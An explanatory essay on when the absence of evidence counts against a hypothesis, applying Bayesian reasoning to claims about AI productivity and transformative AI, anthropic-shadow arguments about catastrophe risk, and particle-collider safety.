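# "If it were possible, we would already see it": arguments from absent evidence about transformative AI

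## When the absence of evidence is evidence of absence

An argument from absence draws a conclusion from the fact that nobody has observed something. It says that if X were possible, people would have observed E by now, and since they have not, X is probably impossible, rare or a long way off. Doctors reason this way when they conclude that a drug is probably safe because it harmed no one in its trials, and a householder does the same when he finds no tracks in the snow and concludes that probably nobody has come by. People who doubt that AI could far surpass its makers, speed up its own development without limit or seize power often argue that if any of this could happen, some sign of it would already be visible.

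In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge used absent evidence to question the claim that AI coding tools had made developers many times more productive. *The shovelware cometh* (Santo, 2026) quotes him asking, "Where is the flood of shovelware?", meaning software produced in bulk with little care for quality. Judge reasoned that if the tools worked as their users claimed, there ought to be ten thousand Tetris clones on the games store Steam. His data showed no such flood, and he suspected that developers were deluding themselves.

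In the same month, Searls's *I've got your shovelware right here* (2025) replied that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when, in Searls's opinion, the tools had become any good. New apps did later surge in at least one place, Apple's App Store. TechSpot (2026) put their number at around 600,000 for 2025, up 30% on the year before, and reported that the store was on course for more than a million in 2026, which would pass its 2016 record of 890,000. For the first quarter of 2026, The Information's *The Vibe Coding Effect?* reported a rise of 84%, while MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) cited a figure of 60% from the analytics firm Appfigures.

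The surge does not clearly refute Judge, because he was writing about developers and TechSpot attributed it mainly to people with little or no coding experience. Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026), in *So where are all the AI apps?*, also found no obvious rise in new packages on PyPI, the central repository of add-on code for Python, after the release of ChatGPT, apart from spikes of spam and malware. Among the 1,500 most downloaded packages, the median number of releases a year rose from five to six in 2022 and was back at five in 2025. Only young packages about AI showed a big jump, and Gallagher and Dimmendaal thought money and enthusiasm might explain much of it.

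The most important disputes are about larger things than phone apps. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each AI helps build a better one. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about a strong version of this loop, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes.

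*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of reasons for doubt, includes the views that nobody can ever build a superintelligence and that computational limits and the complexity of software rule out runaway self-improvement. An argument from absence needs no theory of why something is impossible, only the observation that it hasn't appeared and some reason to think it would have if it were possible.

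### Why not finding something has to count

The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if one takes it literally, and the proof takes a few lines. Call the hypothesis H and the observation E. Before anyone looks, the probability of H is an average of the two probabilities it might have afterwards, each weighted by how likely that outcome is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

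An average lies between the things it averages. So if seeing E would raise H above its present probability, not seeing E must leave H below it. The only condition is that the outcome is open, with P(E) somewhere strictly between 0 and 1. Rearranging gives the size of the fall:

P(H) − P(H | not-E) = [P(E) / P(not-E)] × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

Not seeing E lowers the probability of H by the amount that seeing E would raise it, multiplied by the odds of seeing E. If E was unlikely, the drop is tiny. Suppose the probability of H is 0.5, seeing E would raise it to 0.99, and the chance of seeing E is one in a hundred. Then not seeing E lowers the probability of H to about 0.495.

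Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, made this point with fossils. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, retells his example as an expedition. To learn whether two living species share an ancestor, a team digs for fossils of a creature intermediate between them. Finding one would support common ancestry, because intermediates are more likely if the species share an ancestor. Finding none therefore counts against common ancestry. But few animals fossilise, and diggers find few of the fossils that exist, so the team would very likely find nothing whether or not the species share an ancestor.

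The natural measure here is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. To use invented numbers for the dig, the team might have one chance in 1,000 of a find if the species share an ancestor and one in 10,000 if they do not. A find would then multiply the odds on common ancestry by ten, while a failure would multiply them by 0.999/0.9999, or about 0.9991, lowering them by less than a tenth of one percent. According to Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Sober thinks the slogan is popular because people see little harm in rounding such a difference down to nothing.

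The slogan's history supports him. Brewer traces its earliest known appearance to an 1895 dispute about glaciers. Henry Howorth had argued that no great ice sheet could have carried certain foreign boulders into England, because it would have left a heap of sediment at its front, and he saw none. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied with the slogan, which he credited to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued from an absence. If the sea had once covered the land, as a rival theory required, it would have left traces in "innumerable localities all over the country", and geologists had found hardly any. Bell's positions are consistent, because the near-absence of traces across a whole country is much stronger evidence than one missing heap of sediment.

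### Rate, time and detection

Small reductions in the odds add up over repeated searches. If a thousand expeditions like the one above each failed independently, the odds on common ancestry would fall to about 41% of their initial value. Most of the absences in the AI debate accumulate in the same way, because something might have happened on many occasions and, as far as anyone knows, did not.

Let r be the rate at which an event happens, T the time during which it could have happened, and d the chance that people would notice and recognise any one occurrence. Cut T into n short stretches. Each carries a chance of rTd/n of a noticed event, so the chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − rTd/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the stretches shrink, that product approaches

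P(nothing seen) = exp(−rTd)

The quantity rTd is the expected number of noticed events if events of this kind happen at rate r. If they never happen, we are certain to notice none, so the likelihood ratio of the first hypothesis to the second is exp(−rTd), the probability of noticing none under the first.

| Expected noticed events (rTd) | Probability of silence if the events do happen | Belief in them after silence, from 0.5 | Belief in them after silence, from 0.9 |
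|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.475 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.269 | 0.768 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

In the top row, the absence of evidence barely counts against the hypothesis. In the third row, it lowers a probability of 0.5 to about 0.05, but someone who started at 0.9 would still give the hypothesis nearly one chance in three.

The formula treats the rate as constant, a simplification that matters a good deal for AI. If the rate changes, the sum of the rate over the whole period replaces rT, and years in which the event could not yet happen add nothing to that sum. Searls made this point in objecting that Judge was counting months in which the tools were too poor to cause a flood.

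The formula also assumes that each occurrence has an independent chance of being detected. Sometimes the misses have a common cause, such as the lack of a necessary instrument. Suppose there is an even chance that people can recognise the event, and that if they can, they never miss one. Silence then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−rT), which never drops below one half however long the silence lasts, so a hypothesis that starts at even odds can never fall below a probability of one third.

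The formula also sets an upper limit on the rate, r. If rTd is greater than 3, the probability of detecting no events is below 5%. Anyone willing to reject hypotheses that make the observations so improbable can conclude that r is less than 3/(Td). For example, if no events are detected in ten years and the chance of detecting each one is one half, the limit is 0.6 events a year, or one every twenty months. This limits how often the events happen, but it falls far short of showing that they never do.

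Silence counts much more strongly against an event being frequent than against its being possible. Suppose we give a probability of 0.5 to the event being impossible, 0.25 to its being possible and frequent (rTd = 3), and 0.25 to its being possible but rare (rTd = 0.1). After silence, the probability of "possible and frequent" falls from 0.25 to under 0.02, while that of "possible but rare" rises from 0.25 to 0.31. The overall probability that the event is possible falls from 0.50 to 0.32, and if rT for the rare version is small enough, further years of silence will barely change it. Absence shows that something is impossible only with the further premise that, if it were possible, it would have happened by now. That premise is reasonable for a bear in a small garden, but for a technology still under construction it is usually the point in dispute.

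### Ghosts, drugs and bear tracks

Informal logic calls inferences like these arguments from ignorance, and textbooks since John Locke have listed them among the fallacies. The standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they do not. Yet the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects looks much the same and can be a good one. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argue in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

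Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, explain the difference with three numbers. They are Bayesians, which is to say that they treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them by Bayes' theorem. A test has a sensitivity n, the chance that it gives a positive result when the drug is toxic, and a selectivity l, the chance that it gives a negative result when the drug is harmless. Let h be the prior probability that the drug is toxic. After a negative result, the probability that it is harmless is

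l(1 − h) / [l(1 − h) + (1 − n)h]

With a prior of 0.5, a sensitivity of 0.7 and a selectivity of 0.95, a clean result gives a probability of 0.76 that the drug is safe, while a toxic result gives a probability of 0.93 that it is dangerous. This asymmetry is common because many clinical and psychological tests raise few false alarms but miss a fair number of true cases. Failing to find ghosts is weak evidence against them because nobody has much confidence that any test can detect them. The formula for repeated events uses 1 − exp(−rTd) as the sensitivity and assumes that false alarms never occur.

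Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, tested whether ordinary people weigh absences in this way. They gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues on topics such as privatised transport, and asked how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments from positive evidence scored 4.53 on average and arguments from negative evidence 4.27. The reliability of the source mattered far more, with averages of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones. Ratings were only 0.15 higher when the character had a stronger prior belief. The differences are in the directions the theory predicts, but ratings of this kind cannot show whether people get the amounts right.

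Their other experiment concerned what logicians call epistemic closure, meaning how complete a record is. If the timetable for the 13:00 from King's Cross does not list Hatfield, the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. A newspaper archive that doesn't mention a secret treaty is weaker evidence that none exists. Completeness can also strengthen the ghost form of the argument, which treats a lack of evidence against something as evidence for it. "Smith hasn't said he's not coming" to the staff picnic is weak evidence that he will come if nobody has answered the invitation, but strong evidence if everyone else has. In AI debates, the other camp uses this form when it argues that superintelligence must be possible because nobody has proved it impossible. That inference would be good only if people had searched hard for such a proof and could have expected to find one.

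*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives three conditions under which a failure to find evidence lowers the probability of a hypothesis. The reasoner must not already be certain of the hypothesis. The evidence must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. And the reasoner must take account of everything else that is known. Stephens illustrates the third condition with a cabin in bear country. Clean snow is evidence that no bear has come by, unless a friend who likes to brush away bear tracks is staying in the cabin, because then we would expect clean snow with or without a bear.

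The reasoner must also have looked. Someone who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear has visited, so the condition of genuine evidence fails. Stephens applies the account to the searches for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and for radio signals from other civilisations. In both cases, Stephens concludes, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability that the weapons or civilisations exist, although Donald Rumsfeld and Carl Sagan each used the slogan to resist that conclusion. Stephens adds that the argument gives only the direction of the change, not its size or whether other evidence outweighs it.

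### Strevens's reply: a reason without objective evidence

Strevens thinks the trouble lies in the size of the change. He accepts the proof that absence is evidence, but he reads the slogan as shorthand for a different claim, that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. By objective evidence he means evidence whose weight investigators can agree on.

The narrower hypothesis is that an intermediate creature once lived. If it never did, the expedition is certain to find no fossil. If it did, the chance of finding nothing depends on where it lived, what ate it, how its bones might have survived and whether the team dug in the right place. Experts will have different hunches about these things, so although they all agree that an empty dig counts against the hypothesis, they have no shared view of how much. Strevens points out that without knowing how much, nobody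 can choose between concluding that the creature never existed and that people have not looked hard enough.

According to Strevens, a successful dig avoids the same problem because the uncertain probabilities cancel. To find a fossil, the creature must have lived, it must have fossilised, and the team must have discovered it. If the creature lived, its chances of fossilising and being discovered are about the same whether or not the two species share an ancestor. Those chances therefore appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which leaves only how probable the creature's existence was on each view. The probability of an empty dig is a sum over every way of failing to find the fossil, so the uncertain probabilities don't cancel.

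Strevens points out that, taken strictly, this means no amount of fruitless searching would count as scientific evidence against a thing's existence, short of searching everywhere. He calls that "a rather extreme doctrine" and says he is interpreting the slogan, not defending it.

The doctrine does look too strong, because people can agree on a bound without agreeing on a value. If every party accepts that rTd is at least 3, silence lowers an even prior to below 0.05 for all of them. Strevens's objection applies when one side puts rTd at 0.1 and the other at 3. Starting from an even prior, the same silence leaves them at 0.475 and 0.047, and they will need to learn more about r, T or d to resolve the disagreement, because further argument about the silence won't.

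Geologists offer an example of how to do that. Certain rocks, including blueschist, may form only where one tectonic plate slides under another, and they are missing from the record before about a billion years ago. Robert Stern, whose work Brewer discusses, infers that plate tectonics was not operating in the period just before then. Erosion could have destroyed the rocks, but Stern argues that other traces of moving plates survive both from 1.8 to 2 billion years ago and from the last billion years, so traces from the years between should have survived too. Critics can still suppose that something destroyed the evidence from those years in particular, but they then have to defend that specific claim. In other subjects, we can estimate the chance of detection the same way, by checking whether the same record contains traces of comparable things that certainly happened.

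Brewer goes further and argues that scientists should treat such absences as evidence even when they had little reason to expect a trace, because doing so pushes them to spell out and test their background assumptions. That is a good reason to investigate an absence, but not to believe the conclusion more firmly than the likelihood ratio justifies.

### Four questions to put to an absence

We rarely know r, T or d for anything in AI, but each corresponds to a question we can argue about. Another question concerns the people looking for the evidence.

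1. Would the thing leave a trace, and would that trace look different from what happens anyway?
2. Has it had the opportunity? How many real chances has it had so far?
3. Would people have detected it, meaning noticed it and recognised it for what it was?
4. Could observers exist to see that it had happened?

The strength of the argument also depends on whether it concludes that something cannot happen, happens rarely, or has not happened yet. The same absence of evidence may support one of these conclusions well and another hardly at all.

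Judge's argument is stronger on some points than others. On traces, he assumed that more productive programmers would publish more programs. They might instead write the same number of better ones, or write tools for their own use that they never publish. The contrast between the App Store and PyPI shows how much the result depends on which record is chosen. Opportunity was the weakest part, for the reason Searls gave. Detection was good by comparison, because app stores and package repositories keep nearly complete lists of what they hold, even if PyPI's list fills up with spam and two counts of the App Store can differ by 24 percentage points. Nobody's existence depended on the answer. The argument was therefore decent evidence that AI had not multiplied the output of published software by early 2025. It gave very little support to any claim about what the tools could do a year later.

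Coelacanths show that we can fail to detect something that exists. These fish vanish from the fossil record in the Cretaceous, the last period of the dinosaurs, and palaeontologists long thought them extinct. Then, in 1938, someone caught a live one off South Africa.

### When the observer depends on the outcome

The expression exp(−rTd) leaves out the fourth question because it assumes that somebody is there to look. An observation selection effect is a limit on what observers can see, set by the conditions they need to exist. An everyday kind occurs in telephone polls, which will not reveal the opinions of people without telephones, as Neal (2006) remarks in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

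The case is harder when the event would have removed every observer. A catastrophe that ended all life on a planet would leave no one to record it. Among planets with historians, a clean record therefore has a probability of 1 whatever the rate of such catastrophes, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. People have long disputed whether survivors should reason from that ratio, and some have raised a similar worry about the apparent absence of alien civilizations. One way to avoid the problem is to look for precursors, smaller events of the same kind that leave witnesses alive.

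These disputes involve two rules for reasoning about one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Neal takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers of your kind. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. SIA is normally added to SSA, and "SIA" below means the two together.

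Imagine a fair coin toss determines how many people will ever exist. There will be 10 people if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails, and each person has a number, starting from 1. You wake up knowing all this but not your number. Later you learn that you are number 7.

| What you know | Probability of the 10-person world under SSA | Under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Only how the coin works | 1/2 | 1/2 |
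| You exist | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| You are number 7 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, your existence doesn't favour either world, because both contain people and you were bound to be one of them. Learning that you are number 7 does shift the odds, by a factor of ten towards the small world, because a random member of the small world has a one in 10 chance of having that number and a random member of the large world has a one in 100 chance. Under SIA, your existence already favours the large world by ten to one, because it has ten times as many people you could be. Learning your number then shifts the odds by the same factor towards the small world, which returns them to the odds set by the coin toss. If your number were 57, both rules would make you certain of the large world.

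Being number 7 is a kind of absence, because you are not among the ninety people who exist only in the large world. SSA treats this as strong evidence that those people do not exist, while under SIA it provides no net evidence either way. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the related argument that minds like ours should make up a reasonable share of all consciousness, so superintelligent AI is probably rare across the universe.

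Each rule faces a standing objection. SSA's results depend on the reference class, meaning who counts as an observer "of your kind". If the class also includes 1,000 people who exist whichever way the coin falls, your chance of being number 7 becomes 1/1,010 in the small world and 1/1,100 in the large one. The probability of the small world then drops from 0.91 to 0.52, although nothing about the coin or your number has changed. Neal thinks this is fatal to SSA, because a choice of reference class reflects no belief about the world and so should not change anyone's beliefs about facts. Under SIA, the size of the class cancels out.

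The objection to SIA is Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment. In it, two theories of the cosmos are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but one predicts about ten trillion intelligent species and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA will consider the first theory a trillion times more likely. The philosopher will keep believing it despite almost any experimental evidence against it, because the chance that an experiment was botched or fraudulent is far greater than one in a trillion.

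Neal proposes dropping both rules and conditioning on everything one knows, including every memory. One then asks how probable each theory makes it that *someone* with exactly those memories exists. His method gives the same answer as SIA where the SIA calculation is clear. He also argues that the presumptuous philosopher is right when the theories differ only in how densely observers fill a universe of fixed size, but that no clear conclusion follows when they differ in the size of the universe.

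## Life on Earth has survived: what survivors can infer from it

Life has existed on Earth for nearly four billion years and nothing has wiped it out, so it is natural to conclude that catastrophes large enough to do so are rare. On three of the four questions, this is about as strong as an argument from absence can be. A sterile planet looks nothing like ours, there have been billions of years in which asteroids or volcanoes could have caused such a catastrophe, and nobody could have missed it. With T at four billion years and d at 1, the limit of 3/(Td) puts the rate below one such catastrophe every 1.3 billion years.

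The problem is with the fourth question, whether observers could exist to see that it had happened. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, reject the argument because "observers are by definition in places lucky enough to have avoided destruction". Suppose something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Nearly every planet would be dead, but in a large enough universe a few would escape by luck. Any observers would live on one of those few planets. Its past would look as free of catastrophe as it would in a safe universe, but the planet would soon be sterilised too.

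Tegmark and Bostrom considered asteroids, exploding stars, hostile space-colonising robots and some stranger threats from physics. One of these is vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### The supervolcano model

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, quantified the worry and extended it to disasters that people might survive. The anthropic shadow is the set of past events that observers could not find in their own history because the events would have prevented them from existing. Their example is an eruption on the scale of the one at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which may have cut humanity to about a thousand people, though that claim is controversial. They suppose that such an eruption has a probability P of 0.5 in any million years, and that humanity has a probability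 Q of 0.1 of surviving one.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets at the start of the million years. Five hundred have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and 50 of them come through it. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In symbols, the share is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true probability is one half, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who estimate the risk from their own history will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković had already published the model with the same numbers in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

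The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues therefore say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to kill everyone. They see a possible sign of the effect in the impact record, which has no very large recent craters. Nobody could discover that an object 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth in the last million years. They recommend relying on evidence from beyond Earth, such as surveys of orbiting asteroids and of supernovae in other galaxies.

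### Two effects that cancel

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the figure of 1/11 but rejects what Ćirković and colleagues infer from it. He imagines Jack, who belongs to the latest of many generations on a planet like the one they describe. Jack knows Q, counts the eruptions recorded in the rocks and wants to estimate P. He also knows that none of the eruptions was fatal.

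That life has lasted so long is evidence that P is low, because with frequent eruptions it would probably have ended by now. Once Jack has taken survival into account, the number of eruptions points to a value of P higher than the count suggests, because survivors tend to have had quiet histories. Ćirković and colleagues rely on this upward correction and leave out the evidence that survival itself provides. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

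[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The danger to life appears only in the factor Q^k, which does not contain P. When Jack compares two values of P, Q^k cancels, leaving the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses.

For instance, take eleven periods with one eruption, keep Q at 0.1, and compare a P of 1/2 with a P of 1/11.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Rate it favours |
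|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.391 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption on record, given survival | 0.386 | 0.099 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.0386 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

One head in eleven tosses of a coin would also favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by 72 to 1. The figure of 5.5 applies to a different question, which is what record a survivor should expect if P is already known to be one half. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor reads a test result without asking how common the disease is.

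If every eruption is fatal, survivors will find no past eruptions. Thomas thinks they should still conclude that eruptions are rare, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times should conclude that heads is very unlikely. The true chance of heads is probably a little above zero, so the observed frequency is probably too low, but this is so whether or not heads would have killed the observer.

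### Fishing nets and Martians

Much of the appeal of the anthropic shadow comes from comparisons with ordinary selection effects. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and every fish she catches is longer than six inches. She has learned little or nothing about whether the pond contains smaller fish, because her net could not have caught one.

Thomas replies that it depends on what Sarah can infer from the holes. If she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, then six-inch holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in this case either, so evidence isn't worthless just because she could not have seen otherwise. Jack's survival is like the holes in this net, because it is a fact about his situation that bears on what he wants to know.

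The same goes for survivorship bias. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He would learn a great deal if he picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them reached 100.

To decide which researcher Jack resembles, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars, where nothing threatens to end life. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so no part of Earth's history is in shadow for her, and she can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. If Jack and Jill share everything they know about the two planets, including that they both exist, the only remaining difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more probable on one value of P than on another, so Jack should believe what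 Jill believes.

Thomas holds that in ordinary situations people should match their beliefs to known chances, without first asking how the outcome would affect the number of people who ever exist. He admits that this premise will be controversial. Someone who applies SSA before anything else would disagree with it.

### Two estimates recalculated

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival to put an upper bound on the risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is exp(−μt). A rate of 10⁻⁸ makes 200,000 years of survival almost certain, while a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵, about one in 14,000 a year, gives it a probability of about one in a million. Survival therefore favours the lower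 rate by about a million to one. If a ratio of ten to one is enough to reject a rate, the upper bound falls to one in 87,000 a year, and using the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* lowers it to one in 870,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then asked what would change if humans needed time to become capable of studying their own past. Very little changes if that step comes at random. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few species that became observers would mostly have done so unusually early, and they would find a history much shorter than 200,000 years behind them. The evidence disappears only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed time τ. The likelihood is then exp(−μ(t − τ)), which is 1 for every value of μ when τ equals t. They thought this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern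 behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas argues that even a fixed τ would make no difference. The adjusted calculation takes it for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and asks only what the remaining years add. But lasting that long is evidence too. Including it gives

P(observers by now | survival until now) × exp(−μt)

The factor on the left does not depend on μ, so the ratio stays at a million to one.

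Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their limit with records that selection affects much less. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record shows about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Both fit a low natural extinction rate. None of this limits the risk from dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war or an AI takeover, because our record of surviving them begins only when the technology exists.

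Thomas also criticises the method Tegmark and Bostrom devised to get around the selection effect. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early, before disaster reached their part of space. Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of when habitable planets form, they calculated that if sterilising catastrophes happened more often than once every 2.5 billion years on average, a typical observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as Earth did.

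This calculation also assumes that observers evolved. Thomas counts all 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as survival and applies the same 5% standard, which gives a minimum average interval of about 4.5 billion years. The straightforward argument that Tegmark and Bostrom set out to replace gives the stronger assurance.

Both figures suit vacuum decay better than the other dangers on the list. The physicist Adrian Kent (*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*) points out that Tegmark and Bostrom's formula treats a catastrophe as equally able to prevent a planet from forming and to destroy it afterwards. But an asteroid cannot hit a planet that hasn't formed, and a stray black hole that arrived before the planet formed would probably have moved on by the time it did. Kent concludes that Earth's date of formation gives no information about the rate of such dangers. For them, only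 the 4.6 billion years since Earth formed count as survival, and the 5% standard gives an interval of about 1.5 billion years.

### Other planets and earlier observers

Jill watches one particular planet. If she had instead found Earth by searching a million planets for one with people on it, she would be like the researcher who went looking for centenarians. Earth's survival would then tell her little about how dangerous planets are in general. Some defenders of the shadow think our position is closer to this second case.

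In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Trammell worked out what SSA and SIA imply in small examples. Suppose that, with equal probability, either every planet has a 50% risk of extinction after its first period or no planet has any risk. Each planet lasts at most two periods, with one observer in each. The table gives the probability an observer should assign to the dangerous hypothesis. The first two rows use Trammell's examples, and the other two extend them.

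| Planets sharing the risk | SSA, period 1 | SSA, period 2 | SIA, period 1 | SIA, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Two | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Very many | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Very many, with no observers before period 2 | none exist | 0.50 | none exist | 0.33 |

With one planet, both rules give a survivor a one-third probability of danger. The same figure is right for someone who thought the daily chance of rain was equally likely to be 50% or zero, and then saw one dry day. With more planets the rules disagree, because SSA favours worlds in which a larger share of observers are where you are. The same reasoning is behind the doomsday argument, that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. But in the first three rows, survival lowers the probability of danger under both rules.

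A complete shadow would leave that probability at one half. Trammell thinks this would require a rule that first picks a moment in time and then a world with somebody alive at that moment, and he doubts that anyone accepts such a rule.

The last row gives that result without a special rule. If nobody can exist until the danger has passed, every observer has a clean record however great the danger was, so under SSA the record is no evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom described a similar situation, in which intelligence takes billions of years to evolve. Their objection can therefore still hold against Thomas's reply, but only for someone who accepts SSA and believes that a great many planets share the same unknown risk and that observers could hardly have appeared any sooner. It fails under SIA, because there are twice as many observers in period two if the safe hypothesis is true.

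Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends something like that last condition. He proposes counting as observers only people who can think about the anthropic shadow, and estimates that such people have existed for about 50 years. This raises the standing objection to SSA again, because the answer depends on whom one counts.

Turchin has another argument that doesn't require this choice. Imagine 10,000 planets where life has a 1% chance of surviving and ten where it is sure to survive. About 100 of the dangerous planets will have observers, compared with ten of the safe ones, so an observer is probably a lucky survivor. This arithmetic is correct and compatible with Thomas. The odds that a planet is dangerous are 1,000 to 1 before taking survival into account and 10 to 1 afterward, so survival is strong evidence of safety, but not strong enough to outweigh the initial odds. Whether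 real planets resemble this example is a question for astronomy and climate science. Turchin cites simulations suggesting that chance helped keep Earth habitable. He concedes that SIA is a strong argument against extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years.

Turchin's larger concern is what he calls anthropic fragility. If some catastrophe has been building up and is overdue, a small human action with no precedent in nature could set it off, as a pin bursts a stretched balloon. A long record of survival is much weaker evidence against this risk, because it limits the average rate of past catastrophes but not the effect of a new disturbance. To rule the risk out, one would have to show that similar disturbances have already occurred naturally without causing the catastrophe. Physicists had to show this for particle colliders, which are among Turchin's examples.

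### Colliders and dead stars

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) began work near Geneva in 2009, some people feared that its collisions might make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about vacuum decay or strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into strange matter.

The usual reassurance about colliders was an argument from absence. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years, some with far more energy than any collider can produce, and both are still here. Hut and Rees made this kind of argument about vacuum decay in 1983. Ćirković and colleagues replied that Hut and Rees's argument "should provide us no comfort", because nobody could have observed the alternative. They found the same error in the LHC's own safety study.

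If Thomas is right, Earth's survival is some evidence of safety. But apart from any problem with observers, Earth may never have faced the danger a collider could create. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, point out that a cosmic ray hits a target that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision makes keeps moving at enormous speed. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and some of the products could be slow enough for Earth's gravity to hold them. Cosmic rays might therefore have made billions of black holes that flew straight through the planet, in which case Earth's survival would not show whether one that stayed would be harmless.

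An electrically charged black hole would lose energy as it passed through matter. Giddings and Mangano calculate that Earth would stop one with a mass of up to about seven trillion electronvolts (TeV), and that the Sun would stop any heavier one that the LHC could make. The long lives of Earth and the Sun therefore seem to rule out danger from charged black holes. But a neutral black hole would interact only through gravity. It would probably hit about one particle on its way through Earth, and even the Sun could not stop it.

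White dwarfs can. These are the burnt-out cores of ordinary stars, with roughly the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of a planet. Giddings and Mangano considered theories in which gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, because only in such theories could the LHC make black holes at all. They gave the black hole the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. Two cases cover the possibilities:

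- If gravity returns to its ordinary strength within about 200 ångströms (an atom is about one ångström across), a black hole inside the Earth would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to grow dangerous.
- If the stronger gravity reaches further than that, a black hole could threaten the Earth sooner. But cosmic rays would have planted black holes in white dwarfs too, and these would have destroyed the stars within tens of millions of years at most.

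Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The number of trials was also large, because a suitable white dwarf would collect more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years, even if the most energetic cosmic rays were all iron nuclei, which are worse at making black holes than protons are.

Neutron stars are denser still, but they provide weaker evidence because their strong magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, calls them "helpful but not definitive". White dwarfs have magnetic fields too, but the study reports that Giddings and Mangano identified eight with a suitable mass, age and field. One way around the problem with neutron stars is to look at those with a companion star, because cosmic rays can strike the companion and any black hole they make there can fly on into the neutron star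 unhindered.

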